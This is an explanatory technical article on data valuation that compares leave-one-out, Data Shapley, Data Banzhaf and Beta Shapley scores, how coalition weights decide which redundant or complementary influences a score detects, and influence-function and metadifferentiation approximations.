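# Data valuation by marginal contribution: which coalitions should a score compare?

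## Data points, coalitions and marginal contributions

In machine learning, data valuation scores each example in a training set by how much it helps or harms the model trained on that set. An example is an input paired with its correct answer, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it. Most of the methods come from cooperative game theory, a field of mathematics that studies groups whose members produce something together and how much of the result to credit to each member.

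*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) illustrates the problem with an example of 1,000 patients. Each patient provides a medical history and a record of whether doctors diagnosed heart disease. A small neural network is trained on these records to predict the disease, and its accuracy is measured on a separate group of patients. The problem is to decide how much compensation each patient who provided data should receive.

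Data scores have uses besides payment. Training sets contain wrong labels, and scoring each example lets people check the most suspicious ones first. *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value* (Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021) applied this to chest X-rays, where labelling by hand takes specialists' time and the largest collections rely on crowd workers or software, which makes the labels less accurate. Scores can also help a developer who can buy or store only part of the available data to choose the most useful part. These uses require different things from a score, as the measures in Diehl and Wilson (2025), *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, show. A payment scheme may depend on the actual values of the scores, whereas someone who discards the worst tenth of a dataset needs only the ranking near the bottom.

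A score can also apply to a whole collection of data. Ghorbani and Zou scored 22 British health centres by how much their patients' records added to models that predict cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's score was clearly negative. They guessed that this was because age, the strongest single predictor in the data overall, did not separate healthy from diagnosed patients at that centre. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) scored the collections of better and worse answers that developers use to adjust the behaviour of language models. They have in mind using the scores to price such collections, reward contributors and assign responsibility for the model's behaviour.

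### Utility and marginal contribution

A coalition is any subset S of the n training examples, including the empty set and the full set. The utility U(S) is a number that measures how good a model is after training only on S. It is usually accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training.

Defining U requires choosing a learning algorithm and a performance measure, and neither choice is always obvious. For a classifier that tells dogs from cats, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, list accuracy, precision, recall and several other measures, all defensible. An example's score therefore depends on the training set, the algorithm and the measure. Ghorbani and Zou consider this desirable, since a patient's record may matter a lot for predicting whether heart disease occurs but less for predicting the age at which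 it starts.

U must also be defined for coalitions that nobody would train a model on in practice, such as a single example. For the empty set, *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) uses the performance of the best constant predictor, which gives the same answer to every input.

The marginal contribution of example i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in utility when i joins:

U(S with i) − U(S)

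An example's marginal contribution depends on the coalition S that it joins. A photograph of a beagle may help a lot when S contains no dogs, and hardly at all when S already contains forty beagles. An example can join 2^(n−1) different coalitions. For each of the 1,000 patients, that number has 301 digits, so nobody computes all the marginal contributions of a real dataset.

Marginal contributions can be averaged by coalition size. Δₛ(i) denotes the average marginal contribution of example i to all coalitions of exactly s other examples. Δ₀(i) is what i achieves alone, compared with no data. Δₙ₋₁(i) is the change when i joins all the other examples, which is the leave-one-out (LOO) score. Each example then has n averages instead of 2ⁿ⁻¹ differences, and these averages still have to be reduced to a single score.

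### Semivalues and the axioms behind them

A semivalue is a weighted average of them:

score(i) = w₀Δ₀(i) + w₁Δ₁(i) + … + wₙ₋₁Δₙ₋₁(i)

The weights w₀ to wₙ₋₁ are the same for every example. They are non-negative and sum to one, so they can serve as probabilities. In *DeRDaVa*, Tian, Sim and colleagues (2023) interpret the semivalue as the expected average marginal contribution when the coalition size is drawn at random with these probabilities.

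One could combine the n averages in other ways, or ignore them and score examples by some different method. The argument for semivalues rests on a few axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable score ought to meet:

- **Linearity.** If a utility is the sum of two others, an example's score is the sum of its two scores. Accuracy over a test set is an average over test cases, so an example's score for the whole test set is the average of its scores for the single cases.
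- **Null player.** If an example adds the same amount c to every coalition, its score is c. An example that never changes anything scores zero.
- **Symmetry.** Two examples that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- **Monotonicity.** If adding data never lowers the utility, no example gets a negative score.

Papers on data valuation often list only linearity, null player and symmetry. Monotonicity is what rules out negative weights.

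Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) proved that the scores that meet these conditions are exactly the semivalues. Their discussion paper, *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, appeared in a journal in 1981. They wrote about games in general and wanted to measure a player's prospects in a game rather than divide the winnings fairly.

If the empty set has zero utility, any utility is a weighted sum of simple ones, each of which equals 1 when a coalition contains a certain group of k examples and 0 otherwise. By linearity, the scores for these simple utilities determine all the others. Examples outside the group never change the utility, so they score zero. Those inside are interchangeable, so they all get the same score, which by symmetry can depend only on k. Since k runs from 1 to n, a scoring rule is determined by n numbers. The averages Δ₀ to Δₙ₋₁ are n such rules, and none is a weighted sum of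 the others, so every rule is a weighted sum of them.

Two test cases show that the mixture's weights are nonnegative and sum to one. First, suppose the utility jumps from 0 to 1 once a coalition has more than s members. Every example then has a marginal contribution of 1 at size s and 0 at all other sizes, so its score is wₛ, which monotonicity requires to be nonnegative. Second, suppose an example adds c to every coalition it joins. Its score is c times the sum of the weights, and the null player axiom makes that sum equal to one.

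This argument does not favour one coalition size over another. For a fixed training set, any non-negative weights that sum to one will do. In early work on data valuation, Ghorbani and Zou listed three conditions (zero for an example that changes nothing, symmetry and linearity) and mistakenly stated that only the Shapley value, up to a constant factor, meets them and that LOO does not. LOO meets all three. If an example changes nothing, removing it from the full set changes nothing either, and removing either of two interchangeable examples changes the utility by the same amount. A further axiom, efficiency, singles out the Shapley value by requiring the scores to add up to the total utility.

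### The weights in common use

Dubey, Neyman and Weber also considered a rule that has to work for datasets of every size, with the condition that adding a useless example doesn't change any other score. This narrows the choice slightly, because the weights must come from an inclusion probability p. Either p is fixed or it is drawn from some distribution, and each other example then enters the coalition with probability p. All the scores in the table below fit this pattern. The last column describes the weights for a training set of 1,001 examples, where each example's coalitions are drawn from the 1,000 others.

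| Score | Weight wₛ on coalitions of size s | Inclusion probability p | Coalition size with 1,001 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1 for s = n−1, otherwise 0 | 1 | always 1,000 |
| Data Shapley | 1/n | any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | any size from 0 to 1,000, equally likely |
| Data Banzhaf | C(n−1, s) / 2^(n−1) | 1/2 | 469 to 531 in about 95% of draws |
| Beta Shapley (α, β) | C(n−1, s) · B(s+β, n−1−s+α) / B(α, β) | drawn from a beta distribution with mean β/(α+β) | Beta(16,1): 59 on average; Beta(1,16): 941 on average |

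C(n−1, s) is the number of ways to pick s examples from n−1. B is the beta function, which equals (x−1)!(y−1)!/(x+y−1)! for positive whole numbers x and y. When α = β = 1, the last row reduces to 1/n, the Data Shapley weight. A larger α puts more weight on small coalitions, and a larger β puts more on large ones. As β grows, the score approaches LOO. Kwon and Zou introduced the family and argue for giving small coalitions more weight.

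Shapley and Banzhaf weights are easy to confuse because both include every coalition and have the same average coalition size. Data Shapley gives each coalition size the same total weight, split equally among the coalitions of that size. Data Banzhaf gives each coalition the same weight, so most of the weight falls on coalitions with about half the data, because most coalitions are about that size. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) plots both weightings for eight players. Coalitions of three or four others carry a quarter of the Shapley weight and 55% of the Banzhaf weight. With 1,001 examples, coalitions of fewer than 100 others carry about a tenth of the Shapley weight and practically none of the Banzhaf weight.

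### A calculation by hand

A small invented dataset shows how much the weights can matter, but it needs more than three examples to separate all three scores. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) gives a formula for the gap between two examples' scores that involves only coalitions containing neither example. A dataset of three has two such coalitions, the empty one and the third example by itself. In the formula, the Shapley and Banzhaf weights are both one half for each coalition, so the two scores give the same gaps and the same ranking. *Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices* (Saari and Sieberg, 1999) shows that the two can produce opposite rankings when there are more players. It also shows that, for some 15-player game, different indices of this general kind yield over a trillion different rankings.

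So take four examples. A, B and C are interchangeable, and D is of another kind. The task has two possible answers, and a model without any data is right half the time. Because A, B and C can replace one another, eight accuracies (in per cent) cover all sixteen subsets:

| | None of A, B, C | One of them | Two of them | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without D | 50 | 81 | 88 | 95 |
| With D | 71 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

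D raises accuracy from 50 to 71, a gain of 21 points, when it joins the empty coalition. It adds 14 points (81 to 95) when it joins one other data point, 7 when it joins two, and nothing when it joins all three.

A's contribution depends more on which data points are already in the coalition. Alone, A adds 31 points. Among coalitions of size one, it adds 7 points to each of B and C (81 to 88) and 24 to D (71 to 95), an average of 38/3, or about 12.7. Among coalitions of size two, it adds 7 points to B and C together and nothing to either pair that includes D, an average of 7/3, or about 2.3. It adds nothing to the other three together. B and C have the same figures as A.

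| Coalition size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average marginal contribution of A | 31 | 12.7 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Average marginal contribution of D | 21 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| LOO weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley weight | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf weight | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

LOO gives all four examples a score of 0, because the model still reaches 95% when any one of them is removed. The Shapley value of A is (31 + 38/3 + 7/3 + 0)/4 = 11.5, and that of D is (21 + 14 + 7 + 0)/4 = 10.5, so A, B and C rank above D. With Banzhaf weights, A gets (31 + 38 + 7 + 0)/8 = 9.5 and D gets (21 + 42 + 21 + 0)/8 = 10.5, so D ranks first.

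The disagreement comes entirely from the first two rows of the table. A adds more than D to an empty coalition. Once the coalition has a member or two, D adds more on average, since B or C may already provide what A would add. Shapley weights put a quarter of the total on the empty coalition, which is enough for A to score higher overall, while Banzhaf weights put only an eighth on it. The Beta family can favor either example. Beta(16,1) gives A 27.9 and D 19.8, while Beta(1,16) gives A 0.6 and D 1.2.

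A buyer who paid by these scores would give D the largest share, the smallest or nothing, depending on the weights, and could cite the same axioms each time. Linearity, symmetry, the null player condition and monotonicity hold for every column of weights, so choosing a column requires some other justification. Naudot and colleagues describe the weights as an assumption about which coalitions are more likely, or more relevant, to consider. It remains unclear what could justify such an assumption for a training set, since examples do not form coalitions on their own and people usually intend to train only on the full dataset.

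## How coalition size decides which influences a score can detect

The choice of weights matters because training examples can be redundant or complementary. Examples are redundant when they can replace one another, so that removing one changes little, and complementary when they are useful only together. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026) describes simple learners that show both.

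One learner gives each new input the label of the nearest training example. If ten training examples with the same label lie at the same spot, keeping any one of them gives the same predictions as keeping all ten. Another learner sorts numbers between 0 and 1 into those below 0.5 and those above. It puts its boundary halfway between the closest examples from the two sides, and if it has examples from only one side, it gives every number that side's label. With only 0.4 or only 0.6 as an example, it is right half the time, the same as with no data. With both, the boundary falls at 0.5 and the learner makes no mistakes. So 0.4 adds nothing to the accuracy of the empty coalition, but adds 50 percentage points to that of a coalition containing only 0.6.

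### When r of g examples are enough

Suppose g training examples bear on a test case, and the trained model gets the case right exactly when the coalition contains at least r of them. The utility is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. With r = 1 the examples are redundant, and with r = g they are complementary. Values in between mix the two. If g = 5 and r = 3, for example, each example needs two of the others to have an effect, but the model still gets the case right when any two of the five are missing.

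One of these examples changes the result only when it joins a coalition that contains exactly r − 1 of the other g − 1. If the coalition contains fewer, the model is still wrong after the example joins, and if it contains more, the model was already right.

Now let every other training example enter the coalition independently with inclusion probability p. For any particular set of r − 1 related examples, the chance that these are present and the other g − r are absent is p^(r−1) (1−p)^(g−r). There are C(g−1, r−1) such sets, so the example's average marginal contribution is

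C(g−1, r−1) · p^(r−1) · (1−p)^(g−r)

When 1 < r < g, the slope of this curve is zero where (r−1)/p = (g−r)/(1−p), so the curve peaks at p = (r−1)/(g−1). At that value of p, the coalition contains, on average, the r − 1 companions that the example needs. When r = 1, the curve peaks at p = 0 and falls as p increases, which is a case of diminishing returns, or submodularity. When r = g, it peaks at p = 1.

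The size of the whole dataset does not appear in the formula. Coalition size matters here only because it affects how many related examples the coalition is likely to contain.

### Averaging over the inclusion probability

Li and Yu (2023) explain in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* that each score in the previous section corresponds to exactly one distribution of p and is an average over it. Here, each score is an average of the curve above. LOO is the curve's value at p = 1, Data Banzhaf is its value at p = 1/2, and a score that uses only the empty coalition is its value at p = 0. Data Shapley averages the curve uniformly from 0 to 1, while Beta(16,1) weights it by the density 16(1−p)^15, which is highest at p = 0.

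Drawing p uniformly gives the Shapley value. Suppose each example arrives at a random time between 0 and 1 and joins those already there. If an example arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p. Over all arrival times, the example is equally likely to arrive in any position, so every coalition size has the same probability, as the Shapley weights require. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result from the distribution of coalition sizes.

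Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley reverses the usual order of the Beta distribution's parameters. Statisticians normally write Beta(a, b) for a density proportional to p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1), so a larger first parameter makes p larger. The Beta(16,1) score draws p from the distribution that a textbook or software library would call Beta(1,16), so anyone who copies the parameters unchanged will get large coalitions instead of small ones. Lin and colleagues overlooked the reversal when they related their own method to Beta Shapley.

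For a group of five related examples, the averages come out as follows. Each number is the score of one example in the group.

| Examples needed (r) | Empty coalition only | Beta(16,1) | Data Shapley | Data Banzhaf | LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (redundancy) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
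| 5 (complementarity) | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 1 |

Small coalitions reveal the influence of redundant examples because the possible replacements are usually missing. For an example in a group of five, 80% of Beta(16,1) coalitions contain none of the other four, regardless of dataset size. Beta(16,1) therefore almost entirely misses the influence of examples that work only as a set of five. Large coalitions reveal that influence because they usually contain the other four. LOO uses only the largest coalition, so it scores all five examples at zero if the group has even one more example than it needs.

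Every column adds up to 1 (apart from rounding) because, whatever coalition an example joins, it would tip the result for exactly one value of r. A score that is more sensitive to one kind of group therefore has to be less sensitive to another. Data Shapley's score is 1/g for every r, because when examples arrive in random order, the r-th related example tips the result and each of the g is equally likely to be the r-th. No other weighting has a higher minimum score.

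Reliability engineers use the same quantity for machines. If the lifetimes of a machine's parts are independent and follow the same distribution, a part's Shapley value is the probability that its failure is the one that stops the machine (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012, *Computing system signatures through reliability functions*).

Data Shapley therefore always detects the group, but it can't distinguish duplicates from examples that the model needs jointly. Five duplicates score 0.2 each, although deleting four of them would lose nothing. Five jointly needed examples also score 0.2 each, but deleting any one would lose the group's whole benefit. LOO distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 for each duplicate and 1 for each jointly needed example.

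The differences grow with the size of the group. Each of g redundant examples has a Shapley value of 1/g, a Beta(16,1) score of 16/(g+15) and a Banzhaf value of 1/2^(g−1). With twenty duplicates, these are 0.05, 0.46 and about 0.000002. Data Banzhaf gives the same tiny score to each of twenty examples that are useful only together. In a group of 50, about 95% of Data Banzhaf's sensitivity falls on cases that need between 19 and 32 of the examples.

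### Several requirements at once

A test case may also require a model to learn several things, each of which it can learn from several examples. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) built such a task from chains of additions, such as starting at 2 and adding 4, then 7, then 3. A model could learn the same step from several groups of training data. The researchers trained a separate transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on each of many combinations of groups.

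One analysed case has two required steps, each taught by three interchangeable groups of data. Adding a group makes a difference only if the other two groups that teach its step are absent and at least one of the three that teach the other step is present. If each other group is included independently with probability p, the chance of this is (1−p)² · [1 − (1−p)³], which peaks at about p = 0.26. A group scores 0 at both extremes, with the empty coalition because the other step is missing and with LOO because its replacements are present. Beta(16,1) gives it a score of 0.13, Shapley 0.17 and Banzhaf 0.22.

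Heidari and colleagues also tried to predict the results of new training runs on a task with 24 groups of data. A linear model, which adds up a fixed contribution from each group, had a normalised squared error of 0.669 after fitting to 1,024 runs. Their best model that allows for interactions had an error of 0.071. The task was designed to contain strong interactions, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary data. Still, anyone who adds up semivalues to predict the combined effect of a set of examples faces the same difficulty.

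Changing the coalition size doesn't fully solve this problem. In *What Semivalues Cannot See*, Fried (2026) proves that semivalues depend only on the total of each example's interactions in groups of each size, not on which partners it has. Suppose one test case needs examples A and B together, and another needs C and D. Now suppose the pairs are A with C and B with D instead. Each example still has one partner, so every semivalue gives it the same score as before. But someone buying only two examples should choose A and B in the first situation and A and C in the second.

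### Gradual learning curves

With real models, each related example tends to raise the chance of a right answer somewhat, and the model seldom goes from useless to perfect at one exact number of examples. An example's score is then a weighted average of the rows in the table for five examples, where the weight on row r is the gain from the r-th example.

Suppose the first of the five related examples to be added raises this chance by 50 percentage points, and the next four raise it by 20, 15, 10 and 5, regardless of which example comes first. Each example then scores 50 points with the empty coalition, 43.8 with Beta(16,1), 20 with Shapley, 16.6 with Banzhaf and 5 with LOO. The methods rank in the same order as under pure redundancy, but their scores range from 5 to 50 instead of 0 to 100. When the gains shrink gradually, the choice of coalition size matters less, and LOO detects some of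 the group's influence.

The effect can be much weaker in a language model. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) combined 1,000 unique question-and-answer records with 100 groups of five near-duplicates, whose answers differed by one or two tokens (words or parts of words). They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of the records, which corresponds to p = 1/2, as in Data Banzhaf. For each record, they measured how much its presence in the training data improved the model's prediction of that record.

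The average score was 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for those with near-duplicates. If one copy out of five were enough and the others added nothing, the score would have dropped to a sixteenth, or about 0.09. It dropped only to about a third, presumably because further copies kept improving the prediction and because the copies weren't identical. Despite their low individual scores, the near-duplicates had a strong effect as a group, and the models learned the duplicated text better. When prompted with the question, the models gave answers that matched the original much more closely for duplicated records, averaging 0.363 on a standard measure of overlap, than for unique ones, which averaged 0.070.

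Other evidence on redundancy is harder to interpret. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts and tested whether various methods could find the documents that stated them. One method, TRAK, estimates influence from a model trained on all the data, so it is closer to LOO than to a score based on small coalitions. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of these documents that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. This resembles the LOO column of the table, but Yu and colleagues attribute much of it to how such methods average over all the tokens in a document and give less weight to those that the model predicts confidently. Changing both raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods, without changing coalition size. Redundancy may still be part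 of the cause, since a model is likely to be confident about a fact that appears in 50 of its training documents.

For a whole dataset, the learning curve shows which inclusion probabilities matter. It plots the expected utility of a random coalition against the inclusion probability p. At each p, its slope equals the sum of all the examples' average marginal contributions. Where the curve is flat, the scores add up to zero, and if none is negative, each is zero.

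Lin and colleagues plotted such a curve for an image classifier. An attacker had poisoned some of its training data by planting examples to make the model give a certain test image the wrong label. To trace the planted examples, they used the model's confidence in that wrong label as the utility. Confidence rose from zero to one as the coalition grew from roughly 10% to 50% of the data, and then stayed level. LOO measures the slope at the far end of the curve, which was flat and left no effect to detect. Even p = 1/2 was at the edge of the flat part. Since nobody could have known in advance where the rise would occur, Lin and colleagues averaged over a range of inclusion probabilities.

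## The case for comparing against the whole dataset: leave-one-out

Developers usually train the model they use on all their data, so the far end of the learning curve is the part that describes it. LOO measures only that end, where one more example often changes little. Suppose a hospital has trained a model on 1,000 patients' records and one patient asks it to delete theirs. The LOO score is the difference the deletion would make to the model's performance. A score based on adding the record to forty random others would describe models the hospital doesn't plan to train.

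Scores that average over smaller coalitions can be misleading about the effect of deleting an example from the full dataset. In the four-example dataset above, A, B and C have the highest Shapley values, yet deleting any one of them leaves accuracy at 95%. An example can also have a positive Shapley value because it helps small coalitions, even though removing it from the full dataset would improve the model.

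LOO is also simple. It has no size weights to choose or justify. It takes n + 1 trainings, one on all the data and one without each example, which makes 1,001 for the 1,000 patients. People generally have to estimate Shapley and Banzhaf values from a sample of coalitions. In its survey of valuation methods, *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) calls retraining without an example "the most direct and conceptually faithful approach".

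They also point out that LOO makes the same comparison as differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition of privacy for calculations on personal data. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

P[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in O] + δ

When ε and δ are small, an observer can learn little from the output about whether a particular person's record was in the data. Algorithmic stability is based on a similar comparison. A learning algorithm is stable if removing any one example changes the result little, and stable algorithms have guarantees about their performance on new data. Both theories set limits that hold for every possible dataset, while a LOO score is the change from removing one record from one actual dataset.

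### From Cook's distance to influence functions

Statisticians were studying the effect of deleting an example decades before anyone used the term data valuation. For linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, they have an exact formula. Let X be the table of inputs with one row per example, xᵢ the inputs of example i, and rᵢ its residual, meaning its recorded value minus the model's prediction. Deleting example i changes the model's coefficients by

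−(XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

The number hᵢ is the leverage of example i. It lies between 0 and 1, and is how much the model's prediction for example i rises when its recorded value rises by one. Examples with unusual inputs have high leverage because few other examples constrain the model near those inputs.

In 1977 the statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed a measure of how much a single example matters to a regression. Cook's distance adds up the squared changes in all n predictions when example i is deleted and divides by p·s², where p is the number of coefficients and s² is the estimated variance of the errors. This works out as

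Dᵢ = rᵢ² hᵢ / (p · s² · (1 − hᵢ)²)

An example therefore matters most when it has high leverage and the model fits it badly. All the quantities come from a single fit, so linear regression doesn't need the n + 1 trainings.

Most other models have no such formula. Influence functions, which go back to work by Louis Jaeckel and Frank Hampel in the early 1970s, provide an approximation. The idea is to change the weight of one example very slightly, calculate how fast the trained model responds, and extend that response in a straight line until the example's weight reaches zero. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, made the method practical for modern machine learning. If the utility is minus the loss on a test case t, their formula becomes

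LOO score of example i ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

- L(i) and L(t) are the trained model's losses on training example i and test case t. A loss measures error, so lower is better.
- ∇L is the gradient of a loss, a list of how fast it rises as each of the model's parameters increases.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply that loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their trained values, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.
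- ᵀ turns the first list on its side, so that multiplying everything out gives a single number.
- n is the number of training examples. Each has weight 1/n in the average loss, which is the weight that deletion removes.

Without H⁻¹, the score would be positive whenever the same small change in the parameters lowers the loss on both the training example and t. H⁻¹ adjusts for the rest of the data, which Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training examples. Where those examples hardly constrain the parameters, deleting one example can change the parameters a lot. H⁻¹∇L(t) takes the most computation but is the same for every training example, so one trained model is enough to score them all.

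Koh and Liang tried this on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will be readmitted to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving three who had been readmitted and one who had not. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these mistakes, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients were less helpful, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than being a child did.

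The formula assumes that training has found the single lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the changes they measured after deleting examples and retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which meets this assumption. The correlation was still 0.86 for a small neural network, which doesn't meet it. But they tested only the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence, and they restarted each training from the finished model, which avoids most of the randomness of training from scratch.

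### Training noise

Training a neural network twice on the same data usually gives different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives this randomness as one of two reasons why LOO often fails to detect an example's effect. The other is that the remaining data obscures the effect.

An illustrative calculation shows how serious the noise can be. Suppose deleting an example lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on average, and accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With m trainings on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.2 · √(2/m). This falls to 0.01, the size of the effect, only when m = 800. Even then, the estimate has the wrong sign about one time in six. Scoring 1,000 examples this way takes 800 × 1,001 trainings, or about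 800,000, so LOO is no longer cheap. (Smaller coalitions usually make an example's effect larger and easier to detect.)

One remedy is to measure the loss instead of accuracy. On a test set of 10,000 cases, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.01 percentage points, or one case, while the loss reflects small changes in the model's confidence on every case. But the loss is a different utility, so it may rank the examples differently.

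It also helps to compare runs that share their random choices. If the model trained on all the data and the model trained without example i start from the same parameters and see the data in the same order, much of the noise may cancel out. When the results of such paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, the number of runs needed on each side falls from 800 to 80. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such an experiment with GPT2-small, a small language model, and 1,024 training texts. It compares training on the full set with training without each of 50 individual texts, using 50 paired seeds (a seed fixes a run's random choices), for a total of 2,550 trainings. The scores from LoGRA, an influence-based method, had an average correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects. Pure noise would probably have given a correlation close to zero, so deleting a single text seems to have had a detectable effect.

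Averaging over seeds can hide an example's effect on how much the trained models vary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) treats the result of training as a probability distribution over models, and deleting an example can change its spread as well as its average. In one of the paper's small regression problems, the example with the largest effect on the average prediction was not the one with the largest effect on the distribution. Removing the second example moved the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. Someone who needs models to behave consistently would want to keep that example, even if its average effect is small.

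### Differentiating through a training run

A third remedy avoids retraining. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) distinguish the question of how a newly trained model would behave without an example from the question of how a particular trained model would have behaved without it. Training noise limits how well anyone can answer the first question for a single new model. The case for LOO starts from the second question, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so only the data can make a difference.

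Their method works backwards through the training run from the final loss on a test case. For each update, it calculates how that loss depends on the parameters before the update and on the weight of each example used in it. Adding up an example's contributions across all updates gives the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to that example's weight. Unlike Koh and Liang's formula, this doesn't assume that training has reached the minimum of a convex loss.

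Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by deleting random 1% portions of the training data and retraining with the same random choices. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a retest on CIFAR-10 over ten seeds, which gave 0.91 for deletions of 1% and 0.78 for deletions of 5%. The predictions are a linear approximation around the full dataset, so they become less accurate as more data is deleted.

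Scoring every training example for one test case takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, and the total grows quickly if thousands of test cases each need their own scores. Data valuation usually needs less. Chen and colleagues explain that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of test cases, including the average loss over a test set. A developer who wants one score per training example can therefore get approximate LOO scores for the whole dataset with the compute of a few trainings, far fewer than n + 1. No general method for Shapley values uses nearly so little compute without approximations of its own.

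The main limitation is that training has to be smooth, meaning a small change in an example's weight causes a small, regular change in the result. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom write that finding a smooth variant can take work. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, had trouble with this when they trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers grew so large that 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting this growth kept the scores finite, but the correlation between the scores and retraining results was only about 0.2.

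The method worked well over windows of 100 steps. In a model with 152 million parameters, the median correlation was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. One of these three began when the model could not yet solve any of the 200 test problems. An accuracy-based score could have measured almost nothing there, so the result also supports using continuous losses.

With the random choices fixed, though, scores that accurately describe one run may be almost useless for another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Run-specific scores are acceptable for explaining the behaviour of a model already in use, but a contributor could reasonably object to a payment that depends on the random seed.

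Averaging scores over seeds could help if the rankings from different seeds are correlated. If scores from any two runs have a correlation of 0.05, two separate averages of about 76 runs each would have a correlation of 0.8. Each run takes three to five trainings, so one such average takes a few hundred, still far fewer than 800,000. If the true correlation is zero, no amount of averaging will produce a stable ranking.

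### Copies and leverage

Redundancy is a harder problem for LOO than noise, because it would remain even if every score were exact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derived its effect in linear regression. If a dataset contains c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h, then

effect of deleting all c copies = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch) × effect of deleting one

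With five copies (c = 5) and a leverage of h = 0.15, the factor is 5 × 0.85 / 0.25 = 17. The five LOO scores add up to less than a third of the group's effect. As h approaches 1/c, the factor grows without limit.

To see where the 17 comes from, add the copies one at a time to the rest of the data. Each brings the model's prediction closer to the copies' recorded value. Measured as a share of the original gap, the five copies close it as follows:

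| Copies present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed | 37.5% | 54.5% | 64.3% | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| Added by the last copy | 37.5 | 17.0 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 4.4 |

LOO gives each copy the last figure, 4.4 points, and 75 is 17 times that. Here the copies make each other's LOO scores small rather than zero, as in the groups where one example was enough.

The factor depends heavily on leverage. In linear regression, the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of coefficients, so with 1,000 examples and ten coefficients the average is 0.01. Removing five copies that each have that leverage has 5.2 times the effect of removing one, so adding up their individual effects is almost right. The errors are large for clusters of unusual examples, such as a few patients with a rare disease, because little other data can take their place.

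A defender of LOO can reply that 4.4 is correct, since deleting one copy does change the prediction by that much. The mistake is using a list of single deletions to decide about several at once. Someone who wants to delete several examples can delete one, recalculate the scores and then choose the next. This reply is fair for deletion, but it doesn't help divide a payment among five people who hold the copies.

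### From single examples to groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how often individual scores mislead about groups in practice. They compared the sum of the individual influences in a group with the actual effect of deleting that group, using simple linear classifiers on five datasets. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They built many of the groups from similar examples to make the approximation fail.

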